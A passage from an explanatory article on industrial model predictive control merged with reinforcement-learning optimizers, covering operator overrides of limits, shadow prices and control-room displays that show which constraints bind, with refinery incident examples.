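Here γ is the discount factor. The MPC adds the model's estimate of future cost back to this cost, which gives Q(x, u), so it ranks the moves correctly. Suppose a move costs 5 now and leads to a future cost of 14, but the wrong model predicts a state with a future cost of 10. With γ = 1, the corrected cost is 19 − 10 = 9 instead of 5. Adding back the predicted 10 gives the true total, 5 + 14 = 19.

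Nobody knows Q and V for a real plant, so Gros and Zanon use reinforcement learning to adjust parameters in the MPC's cost, model and limits. After each step, the training program compares the total cost the MPC had predicted with the cost of that step plus the new prediction, and changes the parameters to shrink the difference. The method may not find the best parameters, but it can train a second set while the plant runs on the first, so engineers can check the new set before using it.

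#### What an override does to the merged controller

The merged controller enforces an operator's new pump limit as any MPC would, but its learned cost can be out of date. Q and V describe the best the plant can do under the limits in place during training. The learned correction stays the same when the operator cuts the pump to 7, even though both functions change. The harm should be small if the model is good, because with an exact model the corrected cost equals the original. Even then, the controller's estimate of costs beyond its planning horizon would still be based on a pump that can reach 12.

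Learning can also change some of the limits. Gros and Zanon fix limits that apply only to the manipulated variables, so a pump limit of 7 stays at 7. Limits that involve the plant's state, such as a maximum temperature, are soft and have adjustable parameters. They have to be soft during learning because an infinite penalty for a breach would leave the algorithm with nothing to compare. An operator who enters a temperature limit of 18 could therefore get a controller that acts on 18.4. That might be the right correction for a model that predicts temperatures slightly too high, but the operator would reasonably want to know. Engineers can lock these parameters, but the controller then performs somewhat worse.

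#### What the plant gives up

A merged controller has to plan as far ahead as the optimizer and act as often as the MPC. At Kårstø, the coordinator plans 20 hours ahead and the column controllers act every minute. A controller that did both would have to plan 1,200 one-minute steps for all the columns together, unless it used longer steps for the later hours. An economic objective and a nonlinear model make each plan harder to compute.

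Aske and colleagues considered combining all the unit MPCs into one and rejected the idea. They expected a whole-plant model to be too complex to build and maintain, and they expected only a minor improvement over their coordinator. Their argument depends on Kårstø's simple objective of maximum feed. A plant with competing products and changing prices would have more to gain from merging.

In the layered design, operators can switch off the learned optimizer and keep the MPC. With a merged controller, they could do this only if they had a trusted set of parameters to fall back on. Operators also find large controllers harder to understand than smaller ones, and turn them off altogether more often.

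Merging the layers also removes a number that operators could read. An operator who sees a production target of 25 beside actual production of 20.5 can infer that the economics favour more production than the limits allow. After merging, the conflict between profit and the operator's limit remains, but it shows up only in the limit's shadow price, which few control rooms display.

### Showing people which limits bind

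Even if the optimizer adapts perfectly to an override, someone still has to decide whether the override should stay. Guerlain and colleagues designed the MPC Elucidator in 2002 to make such decisions easier. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, shows the display it replaced. One page lists about thirty settings and values for a single temperature, and another shows a grid of gains for 15 controlled variables and 11 inputs.

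The Elucidator instead drew each variable as a small symbol showing its current value, the limits set by the operator and the wider hard limits set by engineers. A clamped variable therefore appeared as a narrow band inside a wide one. Other versions of the symbol showed when a variable was near or past a limit, when its valve was fully open or closed, or when the controller was maximising or minimising it. The design also included trends and a way to try out changes before making them. People in the industry told Elnawawi and colleagues that fewer plants adopted it than its designers had expected.

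Their own display also shows changes over time, with a row for each variable and a column for each minute. The colour of each cell shows whether the variable was free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit, or whether the controller had given up on it. They tried the display on two incidents at the Burnaby Refinery.

In one incident, the controller on the catalytic cracker suddenly cut the feed rate. Removing every variable whose status had not changed narrowed the possible causes from 108 to about 30. The gains and trends of the remaining variables pointed to a column well downstream of the feed, which an engineer looking only at the feed section would have missed. The controller had been raising the steam to that column for hours to keep a composition and a temperature within limits, until the pressure drop across the column surged and forced the feed down.

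The other incident looks more like the side effect of an override. The temperature at the outlet of the cracking reactor kept falling for no obvious reason. The controller had to keep the pressure drop across a valve above a safe minimum, because oil could otherwise flow backwards and cause an explosion. It normally had three ways to do this. One of them, the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, had reached its upper limit, so the controller lowered the reactor temperature, the next cheapest option.

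Elnawawi and colleagues also explain a calculation called partial pivoting, which engineers use to trace such effects. It rewrites the plant's gains to account for the limits that currently bind. In the example plant with the pump at 7, both u1 and the temperature y2 are at their limits, so the free variables follow from them:

u2 = 0.5y2 − 0.5u1

y1 = 1.5u1 + 0.5y2

Raising the pump limit by one unit therefore adds 1.5 to production, not the 2 in the original gains, and lowers u2 by 0.5. An operator can use the same numbers to see why u2 moved when nobody touched it.

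There is little evidence that these displays help. Elnawawi and colleagues collected informal comments from plant engineers but ran no formal usability study, and they chose both incidents themselves. Their display also covers a single controller, so a fault that starts in another unit appears only through its effects.

#### A display for a learned optimizer

None of these displays shows what an upper layer asked for before the MPC changed it. A plant with a learned optimizer needs that as well, and most of the data already exist inside the MPC. For the example plant, just over three hours into the pump override, the top of such a display might look like this:

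| Variable | Requested target | Target in use | Gap | Duration of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 25 | 20.5 | 4.5 | 3 h 10 min |
| Temperature | 20 | 20 | 0 | None |

The duration distinguishes a brief restriction from one that somebody may have forgotten. A trend of the requested target would let an engineer see target windup before the operator lifted the limit, for example if the request had climbed from 25 to 30 while the target in use stayed at 20.5.

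The lower half would list the limits responsible:

| Binding limit | Documented value | Value now | Production gained per unit | Gain stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pump flow | 12 | 7 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Maximum temperature | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 21.8 |

The last column is needed because each shadow price holds only over a certain range. Raising the pump limit beyond 10 has no benefit, because production is then at its target. The temperature shadow price holds only up to 21.8, because above that, staying near the temperature target counts for more in the MPC's objective than making more product.

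The prices should be in units of production or money. The MPC's own multipliers measure squared distance from the target, so they change whenever the request does. The multiplier on the pump limit is 13.5 when the requested production is 25. If windup raises the request to 30.4, the multiplier rises to 29.7, although the plant is in the same state and a unit of pump flow is worth no more than before. At Slovnaft, penalty weights seem to have distorted the prices in a similar way.

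The learned optimizer can't supply these prices directly, because a policy network outputs a target and no multipliers. If the network takes the limits as inputs, software could rerun it in a simulator with one limit relaxed and compare the profit. Otherwise the prices must come from the MPC's model, and they will be no more accurate than that model's gains.

Showing how much production would be gained by relaxing a limit can also mislead operators. The next shift might see that each extra unit of pump flow would add 1.5 units of production and raise the limit, without knowing that the pump had been making a noise. The display therefore needs fields beside that figure for the operator's reason and the time of the change. Operators in a hurry will sometimes leave the reason blank, but the next shift can still use the time to work out whom to ask.

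An experiment could test whether operators would use such a display well. Ranjan and Kaisare's simulated plant already has a screen that lists the MPC's actions in a table. Half the operators could use that screen and half the new one, while the experimenters measured how long each group took to find a limit that an earlier shift had left in place.
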